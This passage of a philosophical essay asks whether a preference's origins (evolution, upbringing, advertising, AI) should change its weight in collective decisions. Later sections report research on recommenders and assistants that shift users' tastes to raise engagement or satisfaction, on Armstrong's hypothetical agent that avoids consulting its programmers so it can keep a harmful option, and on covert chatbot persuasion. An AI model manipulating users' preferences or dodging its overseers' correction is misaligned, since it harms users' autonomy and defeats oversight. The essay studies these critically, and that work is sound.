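*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) makes a broader argument against value realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Street argues that evolution gave us basic tendencies to value some things over others, and that our considered judgements would be very different if those tendencies had been. People in all kinds of societies believe that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was sometimes called for, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street doesn't think that genes dictate our considered judgements, since culture and reflection also shape them.

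Realists then have to say whether natural selection had anything to do with the truth about value. If it didn't, Street compares us to people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. We might have arrived at the truth, but only by extraordinary luck. Careful thought can't fix this, because we can only test our value judgements against other value judgements that came from the same source.

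If natural selection is connected to the truth about what is valuable, realists need to explain how. They might say that our ancestors survived because they could perceive what was really valuable. Street considers this bad science because the truth adds nothing to the explanation. Parents who looked after their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, whether or not children objectively matter.

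Street concludes that realism is wrong, not that we should abandon our values. On her view, what is valuable depends on the attitudes we have, "however we originally came to have them". People can still make mistakes about value, because one of their judgements may not survive scrutiny in light of the others. Her view is close to a defence of present-state rules. She also points out that the argument doesn't depend on Darwin. Any good scientific explanation of our values would create the same problem for realists, even one based only on how our parents raised us.

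### Where does the debunking stop?

Kahane's main objection to Singer is that the argument Singer uses to debunk some values would also debunk values he wants to keep. Greene, for instance, asks whether we can defend ignoring the needs of people far away if we do so only because our ancestors never met such people. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we care about people nearby, so we could just as well conclude that we needn't help anybody. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic might tell him that his backyard is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better.

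Self-interest has an obvious evolutionary explanation too, and so does the belief that pain is bad. Singer tries to exempt the judgement that one death is a lesser tragedy than five from this kind of debunking. He calls it a rational intuition, and argues that it can't come from evolution because concern for strangers didn't help our ancestors pass on their genes. Kahane answers that utilitarianism also needs an account of what is good for people, and that beliefs about pleasure and pain are some of the easiest to debunk. *Evolution and impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) makes a similar objection to a later argument by Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. Kahane argues that if evolution discredits our partiality towards ourselves and our families, it also discredits our conviction that suffering is bad, and that if we can defend that conviction, the argument against partiality fails.

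The debunker might try to limit the argument's effect by reducing our confidence in each value according to how much evolution influenced it. Values differ so much between cultures that evolution can't fully explain all of them, and Kahane accepts that we can roughly tell which are most affected. But the most affected values include some of our most fundamental ones. For example, this rule might discount people's wish not to get hurt but not their views about architecture.

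### From beliefs to preferences

All of these arguments are about beliefs. If Ben simply prefers a stadium to a park, his preference is neither true nor false, so we can't object that its cause failed to track the truth. Kahane points out that the arguments apply even to beliefs about value only if value is objective. Someone who thinks things are valuable because of our deepest concerns has no reason to worry that those concerns came from a process that doesn't track the truth.

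To reach a preference, the argument needs another premise. For Ana's preference it might go like this:

1. Ana prefers the park because she believes that public green space is valuable in itself.
2. That belief is unjustified because of where it came from.
3. A preference should count in a collective decision only if the beliefs about value behind it are justified.
4. So Ana's preference for the park should not count.

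Only the third premise is new, and it is hard to accept. Harsanyi would count Ana's preference because it is what she wants, and she'll have to live with the town's choice whether or not her philosophy is sound. Under this premise, Ana could also lose her say because she has a theory about green space, while a neighbour who just likes ducks would keep his. And ignoring Ana's preference would help the people who want a stadium, even though a debunking argument doesn't support the opposite view.

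The premise makes more sense when a group is trying to find the right answer rather than give its members what they want. If an ethics committee votes on whether an experiment is cruel, each vote is supposed to be evidence about the answer, and a vote with an irrelevant cause is bad evidence. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit's related point that if evolution would have given everyone an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. A million people who agree for this reason may provide no more evidence than one of them, though their number still matters if the aim is to satisfy them.

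### Oxford and Harvard

The same argument can be made about upbringing and education instead of evolution. G. A. Cohen raised the problem about himself in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He had studied philosophy at Oxford, where people generally accepted a distinction between statements that are true just because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. People at Harvard generally rejected it. Cohen accepted the distinction but suspected he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, and having studied at Oxford was no reason to think it sound.

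He had the same worry about religious and political convictions, including the ones he got from his communist family in Montreal. Besides knowing that his beliefs had causes, he saw that people who disagreed with him knew the same arguments and were as clever as he was, so he found it hard to claim that his reasons were better than theirs.

Roger White replied in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that knowing what caused a belief adds little reason to doubt it. If clever and well-informed people disagree with Cohen, that may be a reason for doubt, but it would be just as good a reason if he didn't know why they disagreed. Miriam Schoenfield argued in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that evidence sometimes permits more than one reasonable conclusion. In those cases, Cohen can admit that Harvard would have led him to a different reasonable view and still keep his own. If the evidence permits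 only one conclusion, he has more reason to worry, because one of the two universities must have led its students to a conclusion the evidence doesn't support.

Schoenfield's reply works even better for preferences. Growing up by the sea can make it true that someone wants to live there, whereas studying at Oxford couldn't make a philosophical theory true. Neither that person nor someone who grew up in the mountains and wants to stay there has made a mistake.

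### Two natural experiments

Cohen could only guess what Harvard would have done to him. Researchers can sometimes do better when history gives similar people different upbringings.

In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans' answers to surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should provide for people in situations such as illness, old age and unemployment. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after the analysis allowed for how much each group stood to gain from it. The gap was larger for older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer. It shrank between the two surveys, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

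This comparison assumes that the two populations would have had similar views if Germany had never split. In 2020, Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that the regions already differed in many ways before the Second World War. A fifth of the eastern population fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and the people who fled weren't typical. Some of the gap may therefore reflect who lived in the East and who stayed there. But that wouldn't easily explain why the gap shrank after reunification.

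Davide Cantoni and colleagues made a tighter comparison in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces replaced their high-school textbooks with new ones that the government intended to shape students' political views. Because the provinces switched in different years, the researchers could compare students who started just before and just after the change, and use the other provinces to allow for general differences between year groups. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. The students who had used the new books had a more favourable view of how China was governed, had different views on democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were well under one standard deviation, so the opinions of the two groups overlapped heavily. These were students at an elite university, and some may only have learned which answers to give.

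If these studies are right, a vote on pensions in 1990s Germany partly measured what two regimes had taught people to expect. But the studies don't show whose votes to discount, because no group of Germans grew up without an economic system. If living under communism taught East Germans to rely on the state, living under capitalism presumably taught West Germans not to.

### Brandt's test

We could ask which effects of upbringing would survive if people knew the facts, rather than object to upbringing in general. The philosopher Richard Brandt took this approach in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at times when they bear on a desire, without anyone praising, blaming or trying to persuade the person. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure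 or be produced by it, and as irrational if it would disappear.

He also listed four common ways people acquire desires that fail the test. Some desires depend on false beliefs. Others come from a culture that artificially teaches people to like or dislike things, as when parents sneer at manual work in front of a child who might have enjoyed it. People also generalise from untypical examples, like someone who avoids all dogs because one bit him. Finally, early deprivation can exaggerate a desire, so that someone who grew up poor never feels he has enough money in the bank.

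Whether a desire passes Brandt's test depends on how it would respond to facts now. The list is only a guide to which desires to suspect, though it makes the test look historical. Even Dora's dislike of the idea of a cat, which she formed by living with her aunt's bad-tempered one, could fail. It would fail if vivid facts about ordinary cats would restore her old opinion, and nobody would have to find out why she visited her aunt.

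However, some desires from childhood may be so deeply rooted that no fact can shift them, and Brandt had to count these as rational. The more thoroughly parents indoctrinate a child, the more likely the resulting desires are to pass his test. Picturing facts vividly can also destroy desires that have nothing wrong with them. Someone who pictured other people's digestion in enough detail might stop enjoying dinner parties, but that wouldn't show that he had been irrational to enjoy them.

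### Rejecting one's own upbringing

Another option is to let people decide which influences to reject. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky describes Bob, who had a Christian upbringing and no longer considers it a valid influence on his morals. When Bob weighs the considerations for and against abortion, his upbringing distorts the result without his noticing, and he concludes that abortion is wrong. He mistakenly thinks this conclusion follows from the moral beliefs he now accepts.

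Singer suspects that something similar happens in whole societies. People who have stopped believing in Christianity may still have intuitions about abortion, suicide and euthanasia that they absorbed from Christian parents and teachers. Kahane remarks that Nietzsche would have regarded Singer's own utilitarianism as another leftover from Christianity.

A rule that corrected for Bob's upbringing would use the preference he would have if his upbringing didn't affect how he weighed the considerations. Nobody would have to decide whether Christianity was true. If Bob's sister had the same upbringing, reached the same conclusion about abortion and was still a believer, the rule would leave her preference alone. This is similar to Dworkin's view that a craving is a handicap if the person wishes he didn't have it, except that Bob rejects the cause of his view and not the view itself. Bob's example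 supports a historical rule more strongly than any debunking argument does, because the correction relies on his own standards and doesn't extend to everything else he values.

The difficulty is that somebody has to tell Bob what he really thinks. Yudkowsky notes that he and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about how far to trust what Bob says about his own morals. Bob may also have found new reasons for opposing abortion since he left the church, as Marx might have done for his views on alienation. His rejection of Christianity has causes too. If he lost his faith because his university friends laughed at it, he might also reject that influence once he noticed it.

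A less presumptuous remedy is to tell Bob about the distortion and ask him again. If he changes his mind, a present-state rule can use his new preference. If he doesn't, overruling him would require much better evidence about his mind than anyone now has.

### Counting only what evolution gave us

The evolutionary origin of a value can also be a reason to count it. People have used evolutionary origins in both ways when discussing which values AI systems should have. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider what debunking arguments imply for that choice. By contrast, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses evolution to define what AI should learn.

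As an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, the post proposes using human values, which it defines as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. Its examples include flowers, parks, seashores, honesty and temperatures of around 75°F. These values give only a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes but not others. Human extinction is clearly terrible, for example, but there is no evolved answer to how a society should balance individual rights against group cohesion. Many different utility functions fit the ordering, and societies can choose among them. Ana might be glad to see parks on the list, but her town can't use it to work out how much better a park is than a stadium.

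Debunking arguments don't affect this proposal, because it never claims that evolved values are objectively correct. Its difficulty is in justifying impartiality. The post says that everyone should count equally, because humans evolved a sense of fairness towards members of their own group and world trade has now made us all one group. But Singer, following David Hume, denies that evolution gave us any love of humanity as such. Early humans competed mostly with other humans, so concern for one's own group is at least as plausible an evolved value as fairness to eight billion people. To get from concern for our own group to fairness to everyone, we have to reason about which of our evolved values to extend.

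The post itself raises a second problem. Humans evolved to love sugar and fat when both were scarce, and now these tastes can kill us. An AI might ask whether to respect them or to use the tastes we would have if we had evolved with supermarkets. The post concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this. It falls back on something like coherent extrapolated volition, but adds the condition that we imagine ourselves more evolved. Even here, the origin of a value doesn't settle whether to follow it when its effects are bad.

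### Putting utilities on one scale

Evolution might help with a different part of aggregation, deciding how to compare one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi's method of imagining oneself in other people's positions requires extended preferences, which rank whole positions, such as being Gus with 40 cents or being Hana with 60. But people may rank these positions differently.

Ken Binmore, an economist with a chapter in the volume by Fleurbaey and colleagues, thinks social evolution settles such disagreements. In his theory, people's personal tastes change only at the pace of biological evolution, but they pick up their extended preferences by imitating people in their society who do well. Eventually everyone in the society has the same extended preferences, which gives them a common scale.

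Binmore found that this scale adjusts to people's bargaining power. In the example of the dollar, the Nash solution gave Gus a third because he was averse to risk. His utility is then √(1/3), or about 0.58, and Hana's is about 0.67. Binmore's theory implies that their society will end up measuring Gus's utility in units of 0.58 and Hana's in units of 0.67, so that each of them has 1 unit. An egalitarian who wants them to have equal utility will then give Gus a third of the dollar, and so will a utilitarian who maximises the sum, so both will approve of the bargain that Gus and Hana would have made anyway.

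Binmore accepts this, and thinks ideas of fairness are useful mainly when something new happens and the scale hasn't had time to adjust. People may come to compare each other's gains and losses this way, but that is a poor reason to adopt the comparison. If one group has been weak for centuries, the common scale will make its small share look fair. Elster complained that people's wants adapt to what they can get, and in Binmore's theory the scale that measures those wants adapts too.

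Biological evolution might provide a scale that doesn't depend on power. *Intraspecific economics* (Schulz, 2025) examines the argument that human utilities must be comparable because humans are all one species. Utility here means how intensely people value things, rather than numbers that merely represent their choices, which have no common scale. Human livers all work in much the same way because natural selection favours livers that work well, and because humans share ancestors and differ in only about 0.1% of their DNA. Wanting may also work in much the same way in everyone.

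Schulz doesn't find this convincing. Sugar maple leaves are all similar, but some are twice as wide as others, and a twofold difference in how intensely people want things would matter a great deal in a sum of utilities. Natural selection also doesn't always produce a single design. Tibetan highlanders, for instance, seem to produce haemoglobin differently from other people. Most importantly, people learn much of what they want from their culture. Schulz thinks they may also learn how intensely to want it, for example from Stoic lectures about restraint or from the story of Jacob, who tore his clothes in grief and refused comfort.

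He therefore makes a more limited claim, that utilities may be comparable within a culture. He illustrates it with a computer simulation in which ten families settle a new area. Each family is randomly assigned a way of farming and an intensity of wanting, both on a scale of 100. The family with the best farming method determines the society's founding story, which passes on both that family's method and its intensity. Better farmers are more likely to reproduce, and children move closer to the story's method and intensity as they grow up. Although intensity has no effect on survival, it spreads together with good farming. In one run, everyone's intensity ended up between 70 and 80, and in another between 25 and 35.

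The simulation shows that a useless trait could spread this way, but not that intensity of wanting did. The families converge largely because Schulz assumes that children move towards the story, and they converge less if children pay attention only to the parts about farming. He presents his conclusion as a possibility worth investigating, and expects comparisons between cultures to be harder than comparisons within them.

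If he is right, a rule could use people's upbringing without discounting anybody's preferences. Two people might have the same utility function on a scale from 0 to 1, but their upbringings would be evidence that one of them wanted everything twice as much. The rule would still go by what people want now, and would use their history only to measure how much they want it. But adding up utilities that are scaled by intensity will give more to people from cultures that teach intense wanting, and less to Stoics. Parents could then get more for their children by teaching them to be inconsolable when they don't get what they want. Schulz points out that a multinational corporation or a government agency could also provide the stories, and could use them to make people more or less satisfied with what they have.

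## Wants created by advertising, persuasion and AI systems

Companies already pay to teach people what to want. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that this weakens the usual case for producing more goods, which is that people want them. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. What justifies producing goods is that they satisfy people's wants.
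2. In a rich society, the process of making and selling goods creates more and more of the wants they satisfy.
3. If an activity creates a want, satisfying that want can't justify the activity.
4. So in a rich society, people's wants justify less and less of what companies produce.

Production can create wants through advertising, but also unintentionally, because people come to want what their neighbours have. Galbraith did not object to wants just because their origins were strange. He imagined a man whom demons woke every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, and thought it would be good to supply him with these goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up further, he might do better to get rid of some demons than to buy more goods.

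Galbraith concluded that we can't assume people are better off when production is higher, since their satisfaction may be the same. Satisfaction also stays the same in the town's choice of what to build. Before the sponsor's campaign, the park would have won with a total utility of 2, and after it the stadium wins with the same total. Ben gains what Ana loses, and Cal gets his first choice either way. The sponsor has paid for the music and the scarves, but the town is no more satisfied than it would have been without the campaign.

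Galbraith also thought that a want can't be urgent if companies have to advertise to create it, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he wants food. This argument is less convincing, because someone with high blood pressure may urgently need treatment but not want it until a doctor tells him he needs it.

### Hayek's reply and what survives it

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that society creates most wants, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he denied that this makes the others unimportant. Nobody wanted to read novels before there were any, so Galbraith's argument would also show that Jane Austen's novels have little value. Schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, and employ writers to help.

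Hayek also denied that any producer determines what people want. Each producer influences its customers, but so do its competitors and the customers' friends. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants, Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity".

Hayek is right that a want can matter as much as any other even if somebody else created it. Once Cal wants a stadium, that is a reason to build one, though it wasn't a reason to run the campaign. A narrower version of Galbraith's third step is therefore still correct, because satisfying a want isn't enough to justify having created it.

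The narrower claim can't support Galbraith's conclusion about a whole economy, because most wants come from many sources that nobody coordinates. It also limits only what the party that produced the want can argue. The sponsor can't defend its campaign by citing Cal's enthusiasm, but Cal can still ask for a stadium because he wants one.

### An advertiser, a teacher and a friend

Suppose the sponsor says that its campaign was good for the town because it led to a stadium that most voters now want. This argument is circular, since the sponsor produced the majority it is citing. It would have had a better defence if Cal had always loved football but hadn't known that a stadium was possible, because it could then have cited a desire it didn't create.

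A teacher who gets her class to love poetry can't defend her lessons just by saying that the class now wants more of it. A school that trained children to love obedience could say the same. But she may have other reasons, such as that poetry helps people notice things, or that former pupils who have tried many other pastimes are glad they learned to read it. We find Hayek's example persuasive because we believe there are reasons like these for teaching literature.

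Suppose Ben's friend Rosa takes him climbing because she needs a partner, and he comes to love it. Rosa benefits from his new want, as the sponsor does from Cal's. But she hardly needs a justification, since Ben knew what she was after, he could have gone home after an hour, and nobody else was harmed. The circular defence is a problem only when there is something to defend, such as a hidden method or a loss to other people, like Ana's loss of her park because of the sponsor's campaign.

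The narrower claim suggests acting on the sponsor rather than on Cal, by charging the sponsor any extra cost of the stadium. But if the sponsor would still profit after paying, it gains by changing Cal's mind, much as Dora gained under the housemates' rule by changing her own. Restoring Cal's old preference would remove that gain, but it would disadvantage Cal, who had no part in the plan.

### Can a want from an advertisement be one's own?

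In *Advertising and behavior control*, the philosopher Robert Arrington (1982) uses Hayek's argument to defend advertisers against the charge that they violate people's autonomy. Arrington argues that if an advertisement for hair dye makes him want to look young, the desire may be new and still be his. He adopts Frankfurt's idea that a desire is a person's own if they accept having it. He disowns his desire for a steak sauce whose advertisement he hates, but accepts most of the desires he gets from advertising. As evidence, he says he often buys the same product again without regret.

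Arrington also denied that advertisers usually control their customers. By his definition, controlling someone's behaviour requires intending it, causing it and meaning to secure every condition necessary for it. A brainwasher does all this, whereas a teacher leaves a good deal to the pupils' own interests. He thought advertisers were more like teachers, because they rely on desires people already have, such as the desire for youth or adventure.

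The philosopher Roger Crisp replied in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987). He objected, on grounds of autonomy, to advertising that works by suggestion or repetition, but not to an advertisement that tells him about a sale where he finds a jacket he likes. He argued that people may keep buying a product only because the manipulation worked, and that many people also want not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason.

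Crisp's main example is a cinema in New Jersey that reportedly sold much more ice cream after flashing advertisements for it on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. The story is doubtful. James Vicary, the market researcher behind the best-known claim of this kind, later admitted that he had too little data to support it. But Crisp's point doesn't depend on whether the story is true. If the audience learned what the cinema had done, they would probably still crave ice cream, but they would no longer accept the craving.

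Crisp therefore defined control as making someone act for reasons they couldn't accept as good ones. A student can keep a belief after learning that she holds it because of her education, but a victim of brainwashing can't accept that explanation for a belief and still keep it. Crisp's definition seems better than Arrington's, which wouldn't count even the use of electrodes in someone's brain as control if it exploited a desire the person already had.

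Crisp goes too far when he suggests that not minding manipulation may be evidence of profound manipulation. If it were, nothing anyone says could count against his view. Some people know that perfume advertisements sell a fantasy and enjoy it.

His test would be fairly easy to apply to Cal. Someone could explain to him how the campaign worked and ask whether he still stands by his preference. If he does, there is little reason to overrule him. If he is annoyed by what he learns but still wants the stadium, a rule could leave out that preference based on Cal's own judgment, just as it could correct for the upbringing Bob rejects.

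### Recommenders that change the tastes they measure

Hayek's argument relied on there being many competing influences, so that no single one determines what people want. A recommender system, a program that picks the videos or posts someone sees next, can have more influence than a poster because it records how each person responds and adjusts what it shows them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* updates Galbraith's worry for such systems, which could become very good at satisfying wants they help create. This can happen without anyone planning it. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, training a system to maximise clicks over a long period will reward it for moving people towards those tastes.

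Armstrong, who had proposed the simple model of CEV, studied a related problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). He imagined a machine that is still learning its values and thinks it equally likely that it should value cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that its programmers will answer "cake" if it asks them. It doesn't ask, because causing three deaths has an expected score of 1.5 (half of 3), while asking and then baking one cake would score only 1. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would go to some trouble to be told "cake".

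Armstrong proposed a condition he called conservation of expected ethics. The machine may become more or less confident that cake is right, but its own actions may not change how confident it expects to become. He then found that the machine could still gain by avoiding certain facts, so he strengthened the condition to hold given any particular fact as well. A machine that met the condition could learn from its programmers without having a reason to steer them.

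This was a theoretical result about machines that know they are learning values. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for the sort of recommender that companies actually use:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model on these records to predict how each person's preferences will change. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes that people choose an item more often the more they would value it. The training then adjusts the model until the choices it predicts match the real ones.
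3. Simulate the same people using a new recommender, treating each simulated choice as part of their history when predicting the next.
4. Simulate them again with a recommender that shows items at random. The preferences they develop this time are the baseline, which the paper calls natural preference shifts.
5. Take the items that people chose with the new recommender, and calculate how much they would have valued them if they had the baseline preferences. A large gap between this and how much they value them now suggests that the recommender has changed their tastes.
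6. Train the recommender to keep people engaged while penalising this gap, along with a similar gap between their current preferences and the ones they started with.

In practice, the researchers added up three scores for the chosen items: their value under people's current preferences, their initial preferences and the baseline preferences. With equal weights, maximising this sum is the same as maximising three times the first score minus the two gaps, where each gap is the first score minus one of the others.

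They tested the method on simulated users, because they could check the results against the users' true preferences only in a simulation. They gave these users tastes that tended to shift towards whatever the recommender offered, and made their choices more predictable for some tastes than for others, so a recommender could gain by shifting their tastes. The table shows how much users valued what they chose, as judged by each set of preferences.

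| Preferences used | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Baseline | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best when judged by the preferences it had helped to produce. Its choices had no value when judged by users' initial preferences, and negative value when judged by the baseline preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might not consider a small loss.

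These recommenders trained on the true simulated users. When they trained on the learned model of users instead, the penalty still helped, but the model overestimated the total for the long-term recommender without a penalty, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked that recommender below the one with the penalty, so a company could have used it to tell which to avoid.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that real people might not behave like their simulated ones, and that they had chosen a setting in which the system would benefit from manipulating users. A random feed also influences people, so calling it natural doesn't settle whether it is the right baseline. The penalty applies to good changes too. If a well-chosen video gets someone interested in astronomy, and a random feed wouldn't have, the method penalizes the new interest.

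Because it restrains the recommender beforehand, the method at least doesn't leave anyone in Cal's position, with a park he no longer wants.

### Which version of a person should a system serve?

Sometimes people want a system to change them, as when they use a tutor or a therapy chatbot. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what a system should aim at when its actions affect how people will judge it. In one example, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well. She would end up genuinely satisfied, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

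Their model is like an ordinary model of decisions over time, except that a person's rating of the same action can change with their state of mind. In one example, Bob (not the man who rejected his upbringing) initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates being shown them at 100. A system that adds up the ratings he gives in each of three rounds gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him.

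Following a person's original preferences can also harm them. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but doesn't get round to it. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it. An assistant that follows his original preferences will still motivate him, and will keep encouraging him however miserable he gets.

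The paper compares eight answers and finds a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Only the final opinion matters, so the system gains even more from changing it |
| The person at the start | The system holds people to views they would have outgrown, or makes Derek a poet |
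| The person as they would have been without the system | The system doesn't aim to improve people's preferences, and still makes Derek a poet |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may have to do nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | The system can't plan, and may still use clickbait |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose which |
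| Every version the person could become | One version's objection can stop the system |

The last answer is the paper's own proposal. It allows a policy only if

EUᵢ(policy) ≥ EUᵢ(doing nothing) for every version i of the person,

where EUᵢ is the expected total of that version's ratings. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for some version without making it worse for another. This lets a tutor teach someone if every version of the pupil would be at least as well off by its own lights. But it gives a veto even to versions of a person that only manipulation could produce. In the conspiracy example, the system can only do nothing. A therapy chatbot might have to do nothing too, if some possible version of the patient would rather have stayed ill.

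Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence seems good. Suppose −100 and 100 were a shy man's ratings of a dance class before and after he got used to dancing. Many people would be glad that somebody had dragged him along. So we can't tell which of someone's preferences to trust even from a complete record of what they wanted and when. We also need to know how the preferences changed, which only a historical rule takes into account.

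In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should govern how AI systems affect people's preferences over time, as well as whether the systems satisfy those preferences. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, well grounded in evidence and endorsed by the person on reflection, and to leave the person with more power to act. These conditions can conflict. Someone may endorse a change on reflection even though it rests on poor evidence, or reject a well-grounded one because it is inconvenient.

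### How much can a chatbot change people's minds?

This matters more if AI systems can change what people want. Evidence from politics suggests that they can, but that doing so secretly is harder. In May 2025, for example, people noticed when the chatbot Grok began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach. They recruited voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to a specially built chatbot. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for another eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two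 groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended the experiment with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the stealth effect would be equivalent to a shift of about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and the effect of the open conversation to a shift of about 21 points.

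Stealth persuasion worked poorly partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had had a conversation that mentioned it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. The figure then rose to 60%. Even if only those people were affected, the effect per person was under 0.06 standard deviations. The experiment covered one policy and lasted two months, so it doesn't rule out larger effects from years of use, or on tastes that come up in conversation every day.

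The finding raises a difficulty for Crisp's view that persuasion is a problem because people don't know about it, since the open kind was about ten times as effective here. People in an open argument can see that someone is trying to change their minds and can answer back, so there is less reason to discount what they conclude. They also have to agree to take part. In the experiment they did so because the argument was part of a survey, and an AI company can't easily get millions of people to debate basic income.

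Persuasion by chatbot also tends to wear off. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and the effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o about British politics remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people five to ten months after they had talked to an AI or human persuader, and found that 14% of the AI's effect remained. In a separate study of charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

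A stadium lasts for decades, so it would be unfortunate to choose one because of opinions that will mostly have faded by spring. The town could require a few months between the end of campaigning and the vote. Some preferences the campaign created would fade in that time, and nobody would have to investigate where they came from. But some short-lived preferences that people had formed on their own would fade too, and the delay would work only if the sponsor couldn't quietly resume campaigning the week before the vote.

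### Changed beliefs and changed values

A person who comes to support a basic income may have changed a belief, such as whether people would stop working, or a value, such as how much they care about the poor compared with the taxpayer. Velez and colleagues measured support with three questions, one of which asked whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on. That is closer to a question about values than the other two, but the combined score doesn't separate changes in belief from changes in value. Much of the effect may be on beliefs, since Velez and colleagues quote earlier researchers who found that long conversations packed with information shift political attitudes most.

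If an AI system has changed only someone's beliefs, we may not need a historical rule. Harsanyi's informed preferences already deal with Ron, who wants the wrong medicine because of a mistake, whether he made the mistake himself or got it from a chatbot. If the chatbot told him something true, that improves his preference, but if it told him only the truths that suited its owner, he also needs to hear the ones it left out. We could test for this by giving people the best opposing evidence and seeing whether their attitudes change back.

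This makes some of the examples from 2024 easier. The conspiracy theorist presumably values conspiracy theories because he has come to believe them, so if they are false, there is good reason to side with his earlier self. Derek's case is harder, because he may have been mistaken about what a poet's life is like, or he may have known and become someone who can't stand it. Alice's case depends on how the assistant soothed her. It deceived her if it told her that burgers were harmless, but if it helped her accept a shorter life with more burgers in it, she may not be mistaken about anything.

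The models that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022 and 2024 don't make this distinction. The 2022 model infers preferences from clicks, which makes it hard to distinguish learning that a cycling club exists from starting to like cycling. In the 2024 model, a person's state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Kanwal and Tran, however, separate passing urges, practical goals, a sense of identity and basic values. A chatbot that recommends a better route to work changes how someone pursues a goal, and few people would object. A chatbot that gradually persuades someone that work is all that matters changes that person's basic values, and practical information such as a timetable won't correct that.

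## Implanted and manipulated preferences

Chatbots work by persuasion, which is slow and tends to wear off. Philosophers who write about free will often imagine a faster method. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, and has examined and confirmed those values over many years. She thinks long days in the office would ruin her life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now happily stays late to review a manuscript.

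Suppose their department of five is voting on whether to spend money on a garden or on keeping the library open until midnight. Beth used to want the garden, and with her vote it would have won three to two. Now she wants the library, so the library wins three to two. A present-state rule has to treat Ann's vote and Beth's alike, since they want the same things for what now seem to them the same reasons. Anyone who objects has to say what Ann has that Beth lacks. The obvious answer is that Ann's values are her own, but philosophers disagree about what makes a value someone's own.

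### Three tests of ownership

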